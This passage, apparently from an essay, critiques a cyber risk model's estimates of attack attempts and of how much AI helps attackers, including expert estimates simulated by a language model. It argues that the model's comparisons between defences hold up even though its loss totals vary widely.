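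The cyber risk model's estimate of attempts per group contains an inconsistency. Three calculations gave 150 attempts a year based on the time that attacks take, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on how often a group needs to be paid. The model uses 200, which gives most weight to the first. But the second and third calculations assume that 10% of attacks succeed, while the finished model gives 6.4%. Using 6.4% would raise them to about 550 and 625, both above the top of the model's range of 75 to 500.

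The estimates of how much AI helps attackers are even weaker. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts. Nine took part, and they estimated only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from a language model playing five invented experts. For ransomware, the two groups' estimates of the chances of success differed by 6% on average. The language model's estimates of quantities, such as attempts and damage, were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

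The method also produced odd results in two of the nine scenarios, where giving attackers the best AI of October 2025 appears to lower the total risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to AI hindering skilled attackers and partly to the language model giving narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average without any change in the attack.

For the ransomware scenario with that level of AI, the language model's estimates of annual harm range from about $9 million to $1.7 billion (5th to 95th percentile), a nearly 200-fold difference. AI models have improved a great deal since, and the estimates do not account for defenders also using AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

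A technique count has no such range, but only because it leaves out the uncertain quantities. In effect, it treats all techniques as equally common, effective and damaging, which the Sightings data and the success rates in earlier sections contradict. The model's assumptions are at least written down, so a critic who thinks Lateral Movement succeeds 40% of the time instead of 65% can change that number and see the estimated harm fall from $102 million to $63 million. Readers can also see the mistake in the number of attempts.

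The model is also more reliable for setting priorities than the wide range of its estimates suggests. When a defender compares two defences against the same attack, the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage affect both equally and cancel out. Lowering Execution from 50% to 40% removes a fifth of the harm, and lowering Collection from 90% to 80% removes a ninth, whether the total is $9 million or $1.7 billion. The defender needs to know only the cost of each defence and its effect on each step. Testing can measure that effect much more easily than anyone can count criminal groups.

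The estimates don't cancel out when the choice is between different attacks. A company deciding whether to spend more on stopping ransomware or email fraud needs the total for each, and the totals are the least reliable estimates. EPSS and SSVC don't provide these totals, because they rank individual vulnerabilities. The company's own records of attempts and losses, even for a single year, would probably be a better guide than the model's global figures.
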